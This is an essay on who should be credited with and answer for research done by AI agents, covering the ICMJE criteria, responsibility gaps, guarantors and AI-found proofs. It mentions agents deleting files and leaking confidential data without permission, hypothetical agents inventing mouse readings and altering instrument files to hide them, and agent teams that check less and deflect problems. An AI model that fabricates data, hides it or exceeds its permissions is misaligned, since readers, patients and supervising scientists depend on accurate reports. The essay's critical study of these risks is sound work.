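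*Project Rachel* (Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal, 2026) describes how three researchers gave an AI system an academic identity, with a Google Scholar profile and the name Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar". Between March and October 2025 they published more than ten AI-generated papers under this name, on subjects such as AI co-authorship and pen names. Each paper stated that Rachel So was an AI scientist. Journals and preprint servers would have refused the papers, so the researchers put them on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar could find them. That August, a bachelor's thesis at a Swedish university became the first work known to cite one of the papers, and the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript, which the researchers declined to do.

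A handful of citations and one invitation suggest that editors and index operators assume a person is behind every profile. They are little evidence that anybody valued the papers, which had not been peer reviewed. During the project, Monperrus and colleagues also replaced the system behind the name, a tool for summarising literature, with an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Anyone who judged a later paper by Rachel So's record would therefore have been relying on the record of a different system.

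Humans may still do more of the intellectual work than the phrase "AI scientist" suggests. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems that have proposed a drug for an eye disease and generated millions of possible crystal structures. In each case, according to the paper, people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. If a system searches for a battery material that conducts ions well, someone has already decided to put conductivity ahead of stability or ease of manufacture. That person can fairly claim to have contributed to the idea of the study.

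Bisht and colleagues make an exception for mathematics, where software can check a proof in seconds. A mathematician who asks a system to prove someone else's decades-old conjecture has contributed less to the idea than the battery researcher has. Papers with no eligible author may therefore become common in mathematics sooner than in chemistry.

### Crediting the agent

One response is to list the agent as an author because it did the work. Ryan Jenkins and Patrick Lin defended a version of this in January 2023, the month in which *Nature* announced its ban on AI authors. They criticise that ban in the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *AI-Assisted Authorship* (2023) and propose two other considerations for deciding when to credit an AI writer:

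- **Continuity:** how much of what the AI contributed is still there in the final product.
- **Creditworthiness:** whether a human author would typically receive academic or professional credit for this kind of product.

The agent in the scenario does very well on both criteria. Most of its design, data and text survive in the published paper, and a human who had produced them would expect to be first author. A grammar checker does badly on the second criterion because a human who only proofread the paper would not become an author.

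But the second consideration, whether a human would get credit for the same work, depends on what a field currently rewards. Chemists once built careers on working out crystal structures that software can now solve quickly. A human would have received credit for such a structure at first but not later, although the software's contribution was the same. An agent could similarly lose its claim to credit once its kind of study became routine.

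More seriously, neither consideration concerns who answers for the paper. If the journal listed the agent as the author and thanked the scientist in the acknowledgements, readers would know who did the research. But if a reader found an error, the agent could not take responsibility for it, and the scientist would not have promised to.

The journal could avoid this by crediting the agent and separately naming the scientist as the person who answers for the paper. OpenAI's human team seems to have taken a similar position on its mathematics. A critic quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* describes the team as offering to accept "all responsibility and no credit". This arrangement would describe the scenario accurately, but the journal would have to give up ICMJE's rule that everyone credited as an author must be accountable.

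### The scientist as a senior author

Another response is that the scientist is an author because she did what many senior researchers do. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares two professors. Professor Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, the basic idea for a thesis, a rough structure and some representative citations. Charlie writes a draft and revises it after Smith criticises it. Smith then checks the argument and citations and adds her name as senior author. Professor Jones does the same with a language model instead of a postdoc, and submits the paper as its sole author with a statement about her use of AI.

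Their argument is short:

1. Smith counts as an author of her paper.
2. Jones contributed the same things to her paper as Smith did to hers, so she counts as an author if Smith does.
3. It follows that Jones counts as an author too.

Smith meets all four ICMJE criteria without writing a word of the paper. Someone could object that authors must write some of the text, but Hurshman and colleagues think this requirement would exclude too many people. A 2021 paper on modelling COVID-19 vaccination had over 15,000 co-authors, thousands of whom had gathered or interpreted data. If Smith should not count as an author despite meeting the criteria, journals should change the criteria for everyone, and many human researchers would lose their authorship too.

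The second premise is easier to question. Charlie, Smith's postdoc, also signs the paper and can answer for what he did, but Jones has no such colleague. Hurshman and colleagues accept that she may therefore have to vouch for the whole paper, including the parts the model wrote, and that she will probably have to check it more carefully than Smith does. They conclude, surprisingly, that a careful Jones may be more of an author than Smith.

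This works well for their example, because Jones is writing a bioethics paper. She can check the argument by reading it and the citations by looking them up. Resnik and colleagues' scientist is reporting measurements, and her draft may describe the experiment wrongly without any sign of it in the text. She cannot tell by reading it, for example, whether a robot mixed up two trays of samples.

The analogy also covers fewer cases than it may seem to. Smith and Jones both supply the central idea, so the scientist with a theory about gut bacteria resembles them, but the one who asked for something publishable does not. Many projects will fall in between. *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation* reports that journal editors mostly agreed that humans must remain accountable but struggled to say where assistance becomes delegation.

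Even if Jones is an author, the byline makes her look better than Smith. They did the same work, but Jones is the only author of her paper and Smith is the second author of hers, so a hiring committee comparing their publications might well prefer Jones. Hurshman and colleagues see this as a practical reason to list the model as an author, though they do not commit to a policy. A journal could remove much of the unfairness by labelling Jones "senior author" and leaving the first author's place empty, provided that committees noticed.

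Ryan proposes a new type of article, the Research-Discovery Report, in which a scholar reports a finding obtained from a language model. She would submit her prompts and other records, explain her method, and check whatever is easy to check, such as the references. She would get credit for the report and for her skill in using the model, but would not claim to have made the discovery herself.

This suits the scenario better than senior authorship does, because it is honest even if the scientist supplied no ideas. But Ryan has mainly theoretical work in mind. In a laboratory study, the parts that are easy to check, such as the references, may not be the ones that matter to a doctor who wants to know whether the drug worked.

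### Requiring the scientist to do more

Resnik and colleagues reject AI authorship and would keep the current standard for human authors. If an agent contributes more than the humans, they say, the humans should contribute more from the beginning so that they qualify, taking part in important decisions throughout the project. They admit that adding human work after a study is finished is less than ideal, but it may still make the study more valuable. The scientist could audit the data or the analysis, propose another interpretation of the results, or reproduce some of the experiments.

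Suppose she spends a third week repeating the main experiment herself and finds a smaller effect. She has now gathered data that change the paper, so she meets the first criterion. A new interpretation could also meet it. An audit is a weaker basis for authorship, because ICMJE asks for a contribution to the analysis, and checking a finished analysis is closer to what a good reviewer does.

Critics may call this wasteful. Resnik and colleagues consider a related complaint, that close human oversight defeats the purpose of agents designed to work independently. They reply that gains in efficiency do not justify sacrificing accountability, reproducibility and rigour, and point out that AI agents have deleted files and shared confidential information without permission. Their reply is a good defence of audits and repeated experiments, which can catch such failures.

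A rule that requires a substantial human contribution for authorship gives a scientist a reason to do work herself even when an AI agent would do it better. She might keep one analysis for herself and do it more slowly and less accurately than the agent would have. This would strengthen her claim to authorship but make the study slightly worse. The problem would grow as agents improved.

If a researcher did one analysis out of twenty purely to get on the byline, and then received sole credit for the study, her CV would mislead a committee much as an honorary author's would, even though she did some of the work. The paper would have to make clear how little she did.

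Sometimes waiting for a human contribution would also do harm. If an agent discovered that a common drug damages hearing, a journal should insist that someone competent make any checks the finding needs, but it should not then hold back the warning until the scientist has contributed enough to be an author. Schuklenk, who thinks that a named guarantor is enough, calls the authorless paper a "pseudo-problem".

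### Contribution and the ability to answer

An AI agent's greater autonomy reduces the scientist's part in the research, so it most directly affects whether she meets the contribution criterion for authorship. She can still promise to be accountable. Greater autonomy does not make the agent any less able to take responsibility, but if the chatbots of 2023 could not be accountable because they were not moral agents, the same may be true of a system that runs a laboratory. *AI and authorship*, which sets out norms for "human-led science", makes human authors solely accountable for whatever AI generates or analyses, but a rule like this can only work if the paper has a human author.

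Contribution is also hard for editors to check. Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, says that some people now send it two or three article-length manuscripts a week, with varying degrees of openness about their use of AI. He has no reliable way to verify their accounts of how they wrote the manuscripts. An editor who doubts that the scientist can answer for her paper can send her a difficult question about it, but usually has to take her word for it if she says that the original idea was hers.

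Still, contribution and accountability are connected, because researchers learn much about a study by doing it. Someone who spent a month running experiments knows which samples looked odd and why she excluded them, and can explain this when a reader asks. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that when agents act autonomously, researchers may not know all the details and decisions behind a claim. A scientist in that position can still promise to answer for the paper, as any other author does, but she has less of the knowledge that would help her do so.

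The scientist could pass the reader's question to the agent and forward its reply. Authors in human teams do something similar when a clinician refers a question about sequencing to a geneticist. But the geneticist, unlike the agent, is accountable for her answer. If the agent's reply is wrong, the scientist is accountable for that too, so she needs a way to tell whether it is right.

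## What a human must do to answer for an agent's work

Journal rules make scientists answer for their agents' mistakes, so readers know whom to contact. But the rules do not guarantee that a scientist can tell readers anything useful, or that it is fair to blame her for a mistake she had no realistic chance of catching. If a hospital made its receptionist sign every diagnosis, patients would have someone to complain to, but the receptionist would be accountable in name only, because she could not explain or correct a diagnosis.

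### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a difficulty for rules of this kind in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People ordinarily blame a machine's operator if she misused it, and its manufacturer if it was defective. Both practices assume that somebody knew how the machine would behave and could control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator chose or could have predicted. If it then does harm, it seems unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine. A responsibility gap is a case like this, in which harm or error occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

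An AI research agent seems to fit Matthias's description. Its developer cannot know what it will do with one laboratory's samples, and the scientist who assigned the project did not choose its steps. But people can guard against a kind of error without predicting each instance of it. A dog's owner does not know which visitor the dog will bite, but he knows that dogs bite and can shut the gate. A scientist cannot predict which reading an agent will invent, but she has probably heard that agents sometimes invent things and can check the readings against the instrument's files. The responsibility gap then covers only errors that nobody had reason to expect and errors that get past reasonable precautions.

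Suppose that in the study of whether a common gut bacterium weakens a diabetes drug, the agent invented the readings for twelve mice, and the scientist submitted the paper without opening the data. There is no responsibility gap here, because she could easily have looked. Suppose instead that she compared every reading with its file and reran the statistics, but a flaw nobody knew about had led the agent to alter the files too. If she did everything expected of a careful scientist, blaming her would be unfair. The gap appears when the scientist has been careful, so journals probably cannot close it by demanding more care.

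Science had such cases long before AI, and the Excel error in Pennock's data was probably one of them. Resnik and colleagues distinguish having a duty from deserving blame for failing to meet it. The careful scientist deserves no blame for the false readings, but she has a duty to correct the paper once a reader points them out. So readers can still have someone to answer them when nobody is to blame for an error.

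### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who work on the ethics of technology, argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that blame is only part of the problem. It may also happen that nobody can explain what a system did to the people it affected, and deciding whom to punish would not help with that. They recommend designing AI systems, and the organisations around them, so that people keep meaningful human control. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and it has two conditions:

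- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant human reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing.** What the system does can lead back to at least one person who understood what it was capable of, could have foreseen and prevented the outcome, and knew that others might hold her responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every step. A scientist may have good control over an agent while she sleeps if it stops when samples look contaminated, as she would want, and if she knew when she set it up how it would treat doubtful readings. Someone who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day without understanding the requests has much less control.

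An agent that discards a sample because contamination would mislead readers is responding to the right reason, so it may satisfy the tracking condition even if nobody reads its paper. But the scientist doesn't know that it did this, and wouldn't notice if it failed to do so next time. Tracing gives a mixed result, because the decision to publish leads back to the scientist, who could have foreseen trouble and prevented it by reading the paper, but no human ever considered the decision to discard the sample.

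A scientist who submits an agent's paper without reading it can be blamed for submitting it, because she caused its publication and could have stopped it. But she does not understand the study, and the only reason she can give for anything in it is that she decided to trust the agent, so she cannot answer for its contents.

When a scientist checks an agent's work, her control over the result depends on what she checks. Suppose an agent reports 5,000 readings and has invented 5% of them. If she picks 20 at random and compares them with the instrument's files, she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one invented reading. With 60 readings, the chance rises to about 95%. But this check would not reveal that the agent had chosen the wrong statistical test or that the instrument was badly calibrated, because the readings would still match the files. She is responsible for errors that her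 check should have caught, but it is less clear that she is responsible for the others.

A scientist who reworks the result has more control still. She might redo the analysis with a statistical model she prefers and drop a weakly supported conclusion. The paper then reflects her reasons, and she can explain her choices. But reworking a study at the end gives her little control over how it began. If the agent housed all the treated mice in a warmer room than the others, no later analysis can fully separate the drug's effect from the temperature's.

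Sometimes the person who signs is not the one who had control. Suppose a laboratory head gives a junior researcher one afternoon to check and sign four papers written by AI agents. She could refuse, but perhaps only by risking her job. Moruzzi reports Dastani and Yazdanpanah's condition that a responsible agent must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise, and it is doubtful that she had one. If the papers turn out to be wrong, responsibility traces more naturally to the laboratory head, who decided how much time she would get, so journals that look only at the byline may blame the wrong person.

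### Supervising an agent

Resnik and colleagues think that scientists who use AI research agents must, as authors, oversee the agent carefully, disclose what it contributed, and be accountable for the research after publication. The duty of oversight applies to any tool, but Resnik and colleagues think it matters more for agents, because an agent can work alone and scientists may be tempted to delegate too much to it or give it vague instructions. People in hospitals, factories and universities already tend to shift responsibility onto someone or something else, and an agent makes this easier.

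They propose treating the agent like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, expecting mistakes and giving it critical feedback. They sketch a framework for hypothesis-testing research in which humans are involved throughout the project, not only at the end. Particular fields would add their own steps, such as validating methods and auditing data and equipment. They accept that some routine work, such as carbon dating or screening molecules, may become highly automated, but want close oversight while agents are new to science. They also ask researchers to tell colleagues when an agent performs badly, as they might with a faulty DNA sequencer.

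Early oversight satisfies the tracing condition much better than a final review. A scientist who saw the plan for the mouse study could have moved the cages, but one who reads only the draft may never learn where they were. Some harms also occur before there is a draft to read. Resnik and colleagues worry that an unsupervised agent could conduct research that helps people make biological weapons, and a careful check of the manuscript would come too late to prevent that.

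If an agent fabricates data or plagiarises text, they say, the human scientist is morally responsible for what it did and may also face legal liability. They acknowledge the objection that holding a scientist fully responsible for an agent seems harsh, since universities don't usually hold the head of a research project fully responsible when a student she supervises commits misconduct. They are sympathetic, but reply that the alternative is to hold nobody responsible, which they call "morally indefensible".

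A third possibility is to hold the scientist responsible for her own failures of supervision. Suppose two equally careful scientists both miss the same invented readings, one in a student's work and the other in an agent's. The student is to blame for inventing the first set. If the student's supervisor did nothing wrong, it is hard to see what the other scientist did wrong, since she took the same care. Having no one else to blame for the agent's readings doesn't make her any less careful.

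Still, care that is adequate for a student may be inadequate for an agent. A supervisor has usually interviewed her student, has seen the student's earlier work, and knows that cheating would end the student's career. These are good reasons to trust a student without checking everything, but an agent has no career to lose. Supervisors also tend to check a good student less closely after a year or two. A scientist who did the same with an agent could be relying on a track record that an update had made out of date.

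The scientist may also take credit that she would have shared with a student. If she is the sole author of a study that an agent mostly carried out, it seems fair to expect her to spend some of the time she saved on checking it more carefully. But she would deserve no blame if she did this and the agent deceived her anyway.

Resnik and colleagues are right that humans must answer for an agent's fabrication, if this means investigating it, explaining how it got past them and retracting the paper. Whether a scientist is also to blame should depend on what she did.

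### Reckless and negligent use

Research misconduct under United States federal rules means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. An institution can find a researcher guilty only if she acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so honest error and negligence do not qualify. A regulation that institutions had to follow from January 2026 defines these three terms for research funded by the Public Health Service. A researcher acts intentionally if she means to commit the act, knowingly if she is aware of it, and recklessly if she is indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

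In its ordinary legal sense, negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. A reckless researcher knows about a risk and disregards it, whereas a negligent one may never have thought about it, though she should have. If an agent invents readings for twelve mice and the scientist publishes them, her position could be any of the following:

| What the scientist did | Standard | Could it support a finding of misconduct? |
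|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to fill the gaps with plausible numbers | Intentional | Yes |
| Saw that the twelve readings had no instrument files, realised they were invented, and submitted the paper anyway | Knowing | Yes |
| Knew that such agents sometimes invent data, and submitted the paper without checking | Reckless | Yes |
| Did not know that agents invent data, though a competent user would have | Negligent | No |
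| Made every check that a careful scientist would make, and missed it | No fault | No |

Resnik and colleagues hold that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output is reckless. This is plausible for most scientists today. A researcher who has read ICMJE's warning about AI output can hardly claim she was unaware of the risk. One who has paid no attention to any warning might be only negligent, which would oddly leave her better off than a colleague who did pay attention. Universities could deal with this by training everyone who uses an agent, since trained researchers could not plead ignorance.

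"Reviewing the output" can mean different things. Laboratories don't recheck every letter a DNA sequencer reads, and relying on a well-tested sequencer is not reckless. The same may become true of an agent that has counted cells correctly for years. But a scientist who spends a week improving a draft's prose without opening a data file has reviewed only part of the output, and has done nothing about the risk that the data are false. Whether this is reckless or merely negligent probably depends on whether she realised that reading the draft could not reveal invented data.

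An institution would also have difficulty applying the federal definition of fabrication, which is making up data or results and recording or reporting them. In this case, the agent made up the readings and the scientist reported them. If the agent is only a tool, investigators could treat the scientist as having made up the readings herself, as they would if she had used a spreadsheet to generate false data. But someone who does that with a spreadsheet normally knows the data are false. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that such a charge would be unprecedented and ask for clear guidance on the difference between reckless and negligent uses of agents.

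Negligence can still have consequences. A journal can retract a false paper without deciding whether anybody committed misconduct, and colleagues may trust a careless author less. These milder consequences are probably more suitable for most mistakes that agents make.

### A proof that its authors reworked

In October 2026 the theoretical computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a result that an AI system had found. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) gives faster algorithms for two well-known problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the classical methods take about *n*³ steps. For decades nobody had lowered either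 exponent, and researchers had built a large theory on the assumption that nobody could. The new algorithms take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps, which proves the assumption false, though the savings are far too small to matter in practice.

An Anthropic employee had set one of the company's internal models to work on open problems in the theory of cryptography. Its task was to verify and improve certain cryptographic constructions, but it found the new algorithm instead. The model generated 16 million tokens (units of text) during the session, and nobody intervened. In September Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them.

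Besides approving the model's work, they replaced one part of its argument with results already in the literature, which made the connection to earlier work clearer. They extended the algorithm to answer questions that arrive one at a time, and used this to refute several more conjectures. They wrote the main proof so that non-specialists could follow it. They also generated slightly faster algorithms with Claude, but left them out because those were much more complicated. They state in the abstract that Claude discovered the algorithm and that they take full responsibility for the paper.

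The authors can answer for the result even though no human controlled its discovery. They gained control over the paper later, when they decided what it should prove and how. They chose a simpler algorithm over a faster one because of what they judged readers need, and they can defend that choice. They can also explain why the method works and what its limits are. Before seeing the model's proof, they had tried a similar approach with a different algebraic identity and failed, and they show which properties of the new identity make the difference. They also explain why they cannot extend the result from three numbers to four.

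After the two authors had finished writing, Anthropic used an internal model to check the main results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The list of checked results includes the headline results for 3SUM and shortest paths, but not the extension that the authors derived themselves. For that extension, readers depend on the authors' understanding, as they traditionally have.

Later that month, Karingula and Lovett (2026) reworked the result again in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, accepting weaker exponents in return for a shorter argument. A large group of AI agents explored possible simplifications, while Karingula and Lovett directed the investigation, judged the agents' proposals and refined the proof with help from ChatGPT and Codex. They too take responsibility for the paper.

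Karingula and Lovett credit the central idea of the proof to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had credited the algorithm to Claude. Someone who read only the later paper would get the history wrong but could still get good answers about the mathematics from Karingula and Lovett. A person can evidently answer for a proof without having had the idea.

### Asking authors to explain their papers

Alman and Vassilevska Williams were experts on the problem before they saw the proof. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in their field, worry about authors who lack that expertise. In *Explaining the New Policies*, they observe that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. An author who does this probably could not explain the result well or answer basic questions about it at the conference.

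STOC 2027 therefore has new rules, which the organisers describe as experiments. According to its *Call for Papers*, every author must be human and is fully responsible for the submission, and nobody may be an author of more than five. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. They must also submit a video explaining the paper.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute video on the problem, the ideas behind the proofs, and the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. At least one author must appear on screen and give the talk. AI may help with the slides and the editing, but it may not present. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

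The video is better evidence than a signature. A person can agree to be accountable in a second, but she would struggle to talk for twenty minutes about a proof she could not follow. She might still manage it by rehearsing an AI-written script, and nobody can ask her questions during a recording. A ten-minute live interview would be harder to fake, but STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years, so interviews would take more than 270 hours. The organisers also risk rejecting a correct and well-understood proof because its author is a nervous speaker.

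Only one author has to appear in the video, so it tests whether someone on the team understands the paper, not whether every author does. This seems reasonable for joint work, where a specialist may be able to explain only one part. The decision to keep the videos private is less convincing, because they help reviewers but not later readers, who may be the ones with questions.

The organisers introduced the limit of five submissions mainly to keep the number of papers manageable, but it also matters for accountability, because understanding takes time. A scientist with ten agents that each need two weeks for a study would receive five drafts a week and could spend one working day on each. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematics at once. A mathematician who spent a working day on each would need nearly three years to get through them. The Association for Human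 Mathematics objected the next day that the release was "a demonstration of power" and not of scholarship (AHM, 2026). Even if every proof were correct, one person could not honestly promise to answer questions about all of them.

### Whether checking is enough

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes a traditional norm that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves, and take full responsibility for it. AGMAI, a group advising on mathematics and AI, published the paper in September. These three things used to go together because a mathematician who had found a proof nearly always understood it, but people can now use AI systems to obtain proofs they cannot follow.

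A second result from Anthropic shows that a proof can be verified without people fully understanding it. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) addresses the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Researchers had widely assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, but this algorithm's running time does not. A Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Lean has confirmed the proof, but the site that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

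If answering for a paper means only vouching that its conclusions are true, the people behind this paper can do so with more confidence than most authors. The proof-checking program Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, whereas a human referee may miss a gap. Because Lean is a reliable method, these people would also meet Neil Levy's definition of answerability. Similarly, a scientist can report a temperature by trusting a good thermometer, even if she could not explain how it works.

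A colleague might also ask whether the 3-SAT algorithm could help with a related problem, or why the proof needs a particular assumption. "The computer checked it" would answer neither question. Answerability in Angela Smith's sense covers the choices in a proof or study as well as its conclusion, and someone who has checked only the conclusion may be unable to explain those choices.

Checking is also seldom as reliable as it is in mathematics. Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who could often use stricter methods, describes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* how he checks a promising argument from a language model. He asks two or three other models to find flaws in it, then reads it critically himself. He finds their objections useful but does not treat their agreement as conclusive, because the models' errors are not independent. If three models each miss 10% of flaws, all three will miss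 the same flaw only one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they have the same blind spots.

In a laboratory study, a scientist also needs to understand the research to know what to check. Mice in the same cage tend to share gut bacteria, so ten mice from one cage provide much less evidence about a bacterium than ten from separate cages. A scientist who knows this will check whether the agent counted mice or cages as independent samples. One who does not know it could confirm every reading and rerun every calculation and still publish a result that rests on only three cages. Even if the agent handled the cages correctly, she would be trusting that it had, without checking.

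It is more reasonable to require that the human authors, between them, understand enough to choose suitable checks and justify the decisions readers are likely to question. Requiring every author to understand everything would go too far, for the reasons that Levy and others give about large collaborations. How much the authors need to understand depends on the study. For a theorem that a computer has checked, it may be enough to understand exactly what the theorem states, as long as the authors admit that they cannot explain the proof. For a drug trial, the authors need to know why the agent excluded certain patients, because a doctor may have to decide whether the result applies to a similar patient.

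## Guarantors, companies and institutions as the answerable party

A doctor may write to a drug trial's authors and find that none of them can explain why their AI agent excluded certain patients. If the paper has no eligible author, she may have nobody to write to. Somebody else would then have to justify what the paper reports, correct it if it is wrong, and face some consequence if the error was their fault, as authors normally do. These tasks need not all fall to the same party, since the company that built the agent may have the money to pay for a mistake but know nothing about the patients.

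### A named guarantor

The proposal that particular people should vouch for a whole paper dates from 1997. In *When Authorship Fails*, Rennie, Yank and Emanuel argued that readers could no longer tell from a byline who had done what or who would answer for it. They wanted journals to replace authors with contributors and print what each had done. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who had made an extra effort to ensure the integrity of the whole project and would answer for all of it, before and after publication.

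Journals still list authors but have adopted parts of the proposal. *The BMJ* asks for a guarantor who accepts full responsibility for the study, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. *JAMA* asks at least one author to confirm that she had full access to the data and takes responsibility for the accuracy of the analysis. A guarantor answers readers' questions herself or gets the answer from a colleague, and makes sure the journal receives any correction. Her employer may discipline her if she vouched for data she never looked at.

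The access condition would be useful for papers by AI agents. If a scientist hired an agent from a company that returned a finished draft but kept the raw files, she could not honestly sign *JAMA*'s statement. The 1997 proposal would exclude more people, because it required guarantors to be substantial contributors. A scientist who only assigned a project would not qualify under it, though she could under Schuklenk's.

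Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, suggest that a research team could appoint someone to a more specialised role, an AI validator or AI guarantor, to oversee what AI contributed and take responsibility for its integrity. In the study of whether a gut bacterium weakens a diabetes drug, a validator would know that agents sometimes invent readings and would compare the agent's data with the instrument's files. She might not know that mice in the same cage share gut bacteria, so the team would still need a biologist to check the design. They might also both miss an error if the validator thought counting cages was part of the biology and the biologist thought it was part of checking the agent's data.

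A validator also has to be able to refuse to sign. Hosseini and colleagues warn that AI agents could cause people to lose the courage to challenge AI and report wrongdoing. A validator may also lack that courage if the head of the laboratory pays her and wants the paper published quickly. A university could reduce the pressure by employing validators centrally and letting them refuse.

Good guarantors may become harder to find. Hosseini and colleagues warn that AI agents could eliminate entry-level research jobs and leave researchers with fewer skills. People learn to recognise a suspicious batch of samples by handling many ordinary ones. A laboratory that gives all such work to agents will save money for some years and then have trouble finding anyone who can check the agents' work.

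At worst, the validator would be there only to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) describes how the people nearest to an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A validator who gets an hour for each paper would be in this position. She might be tempted to let a second agent do the checking and sign whatever it approved. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research*, a summary of the essay by Hosseini and colleagues, suggests strict limits on automating some decisions, including approval for publication.

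#### Naming a lead among AI agents

Naming one person helps partly because people tend to do less when they share a duty. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar pattern in teams of AI agents, which can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming a safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

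A laboratory that runs ten agents on one study could apply this finding now by making one of them responsible for checking the data, which would probably improve the study. But this would not make the agent a guarantor in the moral sense. A published specification also improved the teams' conduct, and nobody thinks a document is accountable. The improvement may come simply from clearer instructions about what to check and who should check it.

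An AI agent with the title of safety lead has a task within its team, but it has made no promise to readers, loses nothing if it does the task badly, and keeps the title only until somebody edits its instructions. A human guarantor who stops checking lets down the people who relied on her word, and they can reproach her for it.

### An AI system on the byline and a human who answers

If a journal credited an AI agent on the byline and named a human to answer for the paper, the human would give reasons, submit corrections and face any penalty.

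The usual reply is that bylines would then mislead readers, who assume that everyone named takes responsibility for the paper. Suppose a paper lists an AI system first and Dr Ortiz second, with a note that only Ortiz is accountable. Later papers will cite it by the system's name "and colleagues" and leave out the note, so many readers will know the paper only by the name of a system that cannot answer for it.

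Current bylines can also mislead, since a sole human author appears to have done the research. Journals therefore have to choose whether to risk misleading readers about who did the work or about who will answer for it. The first mistake hurts a hiring committee more, and the second hurts a doctor more. Medical journals have good reason to put the doctor first, because her patients could also be harmed, and the agent's work can be described elsewhere in the paper. The choice is less obvious in fields where errors rarely hurt anyone but credit decides who gets a job.

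Developers would also gain from AI bylines. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms*, Yates (2026) complains that developers already benefit when researchers name paid products in their methods and acknowledgements. Yates, an independent physics researcher who drew criticism for not declaring his own use of AI, wants the praise to go to the people who use the tools.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) proposes that public disclosures normally describe what AI tools did, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, without advertising a particular product. This would reduce free publicity for AI products, but researchers would still have to record the product and version somewhere. If one version of an agent turns out to invent data, readers will need to find every paper that relied on it.

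Guo would not count as human contribution anything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person had done it by hand. Contributions that would still count include choosing the problem, creating concepts and "assuming mathematical responsibility". If he is right, the person who answers for an agent's paper earns some credit by doing so, which means credit and accountability are not completely separate. Such credit is reasonable for someone who spends a month learning to explain the agent's proof. But if anyone who signed could earn it, a person could build a career by signing papers she had barely read.

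### The operator or the developer

Moruzzi notes that when an AI system produces a defamatory or misleading text, people mainly blame its developers, the users who prompted it and spread the text, or the institutions that failed to supervise it, rather than the model itself. For a research paper, the operator is the scientist or laboratory that set the agent to work, and the developer is the company that built it. The two know different things about what may have gone wrong.

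The operator knows the laboratory. Bisht and colleagues point out that language models learn from published papers, which leave out much of what experimenters know, such as which reagents vary between suppliers and which methods several groups have quietly abandoned. If an agent chooses a method that all the laboratory's chemists have given up on, the operator could have stopped it, while the developer probably could not have known that the method had been abandoned.

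The developer is in a better position to notice faults that many laboratories share. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that their answers tended to converge. A single laboratory might find its agent's suggestion sensible and even original, and only someone who could compare suggestions across many laboratories would notice that they were all much the same.

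This suggests that the operator should explain and correct the paper, while the developer should explain faults in the agent, repair them and warn other users. If the paper is wrong, the operator risks her reputation and perhaps her job. The developer may lose customers, but developers often tell users in their terms of use to check the output themselves. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so a developer may have to pay if a defective system injures someone. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a scientist who lost a grant because of a retraction.

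The arrangement fails when the operator and the developer blame each other. Suppose an agent altered the instrument's files. The developer says the laboratory should never have let the agent change them, and the laboratory says no careful user would have expected it to. Both may have a point, but the false paper stays uncorrected while they argue. Journals could avoid this by requiring the operator to correct the paper at once, whoever was at fault, and letting the two argue about compensation afterwards.

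#### The British rule on computer-generated works

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work as its author. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation that asked, among other things, whether to abolish protection for computer-generated works. Moruzzi, writing in November 2026, still presents the rule as current law.

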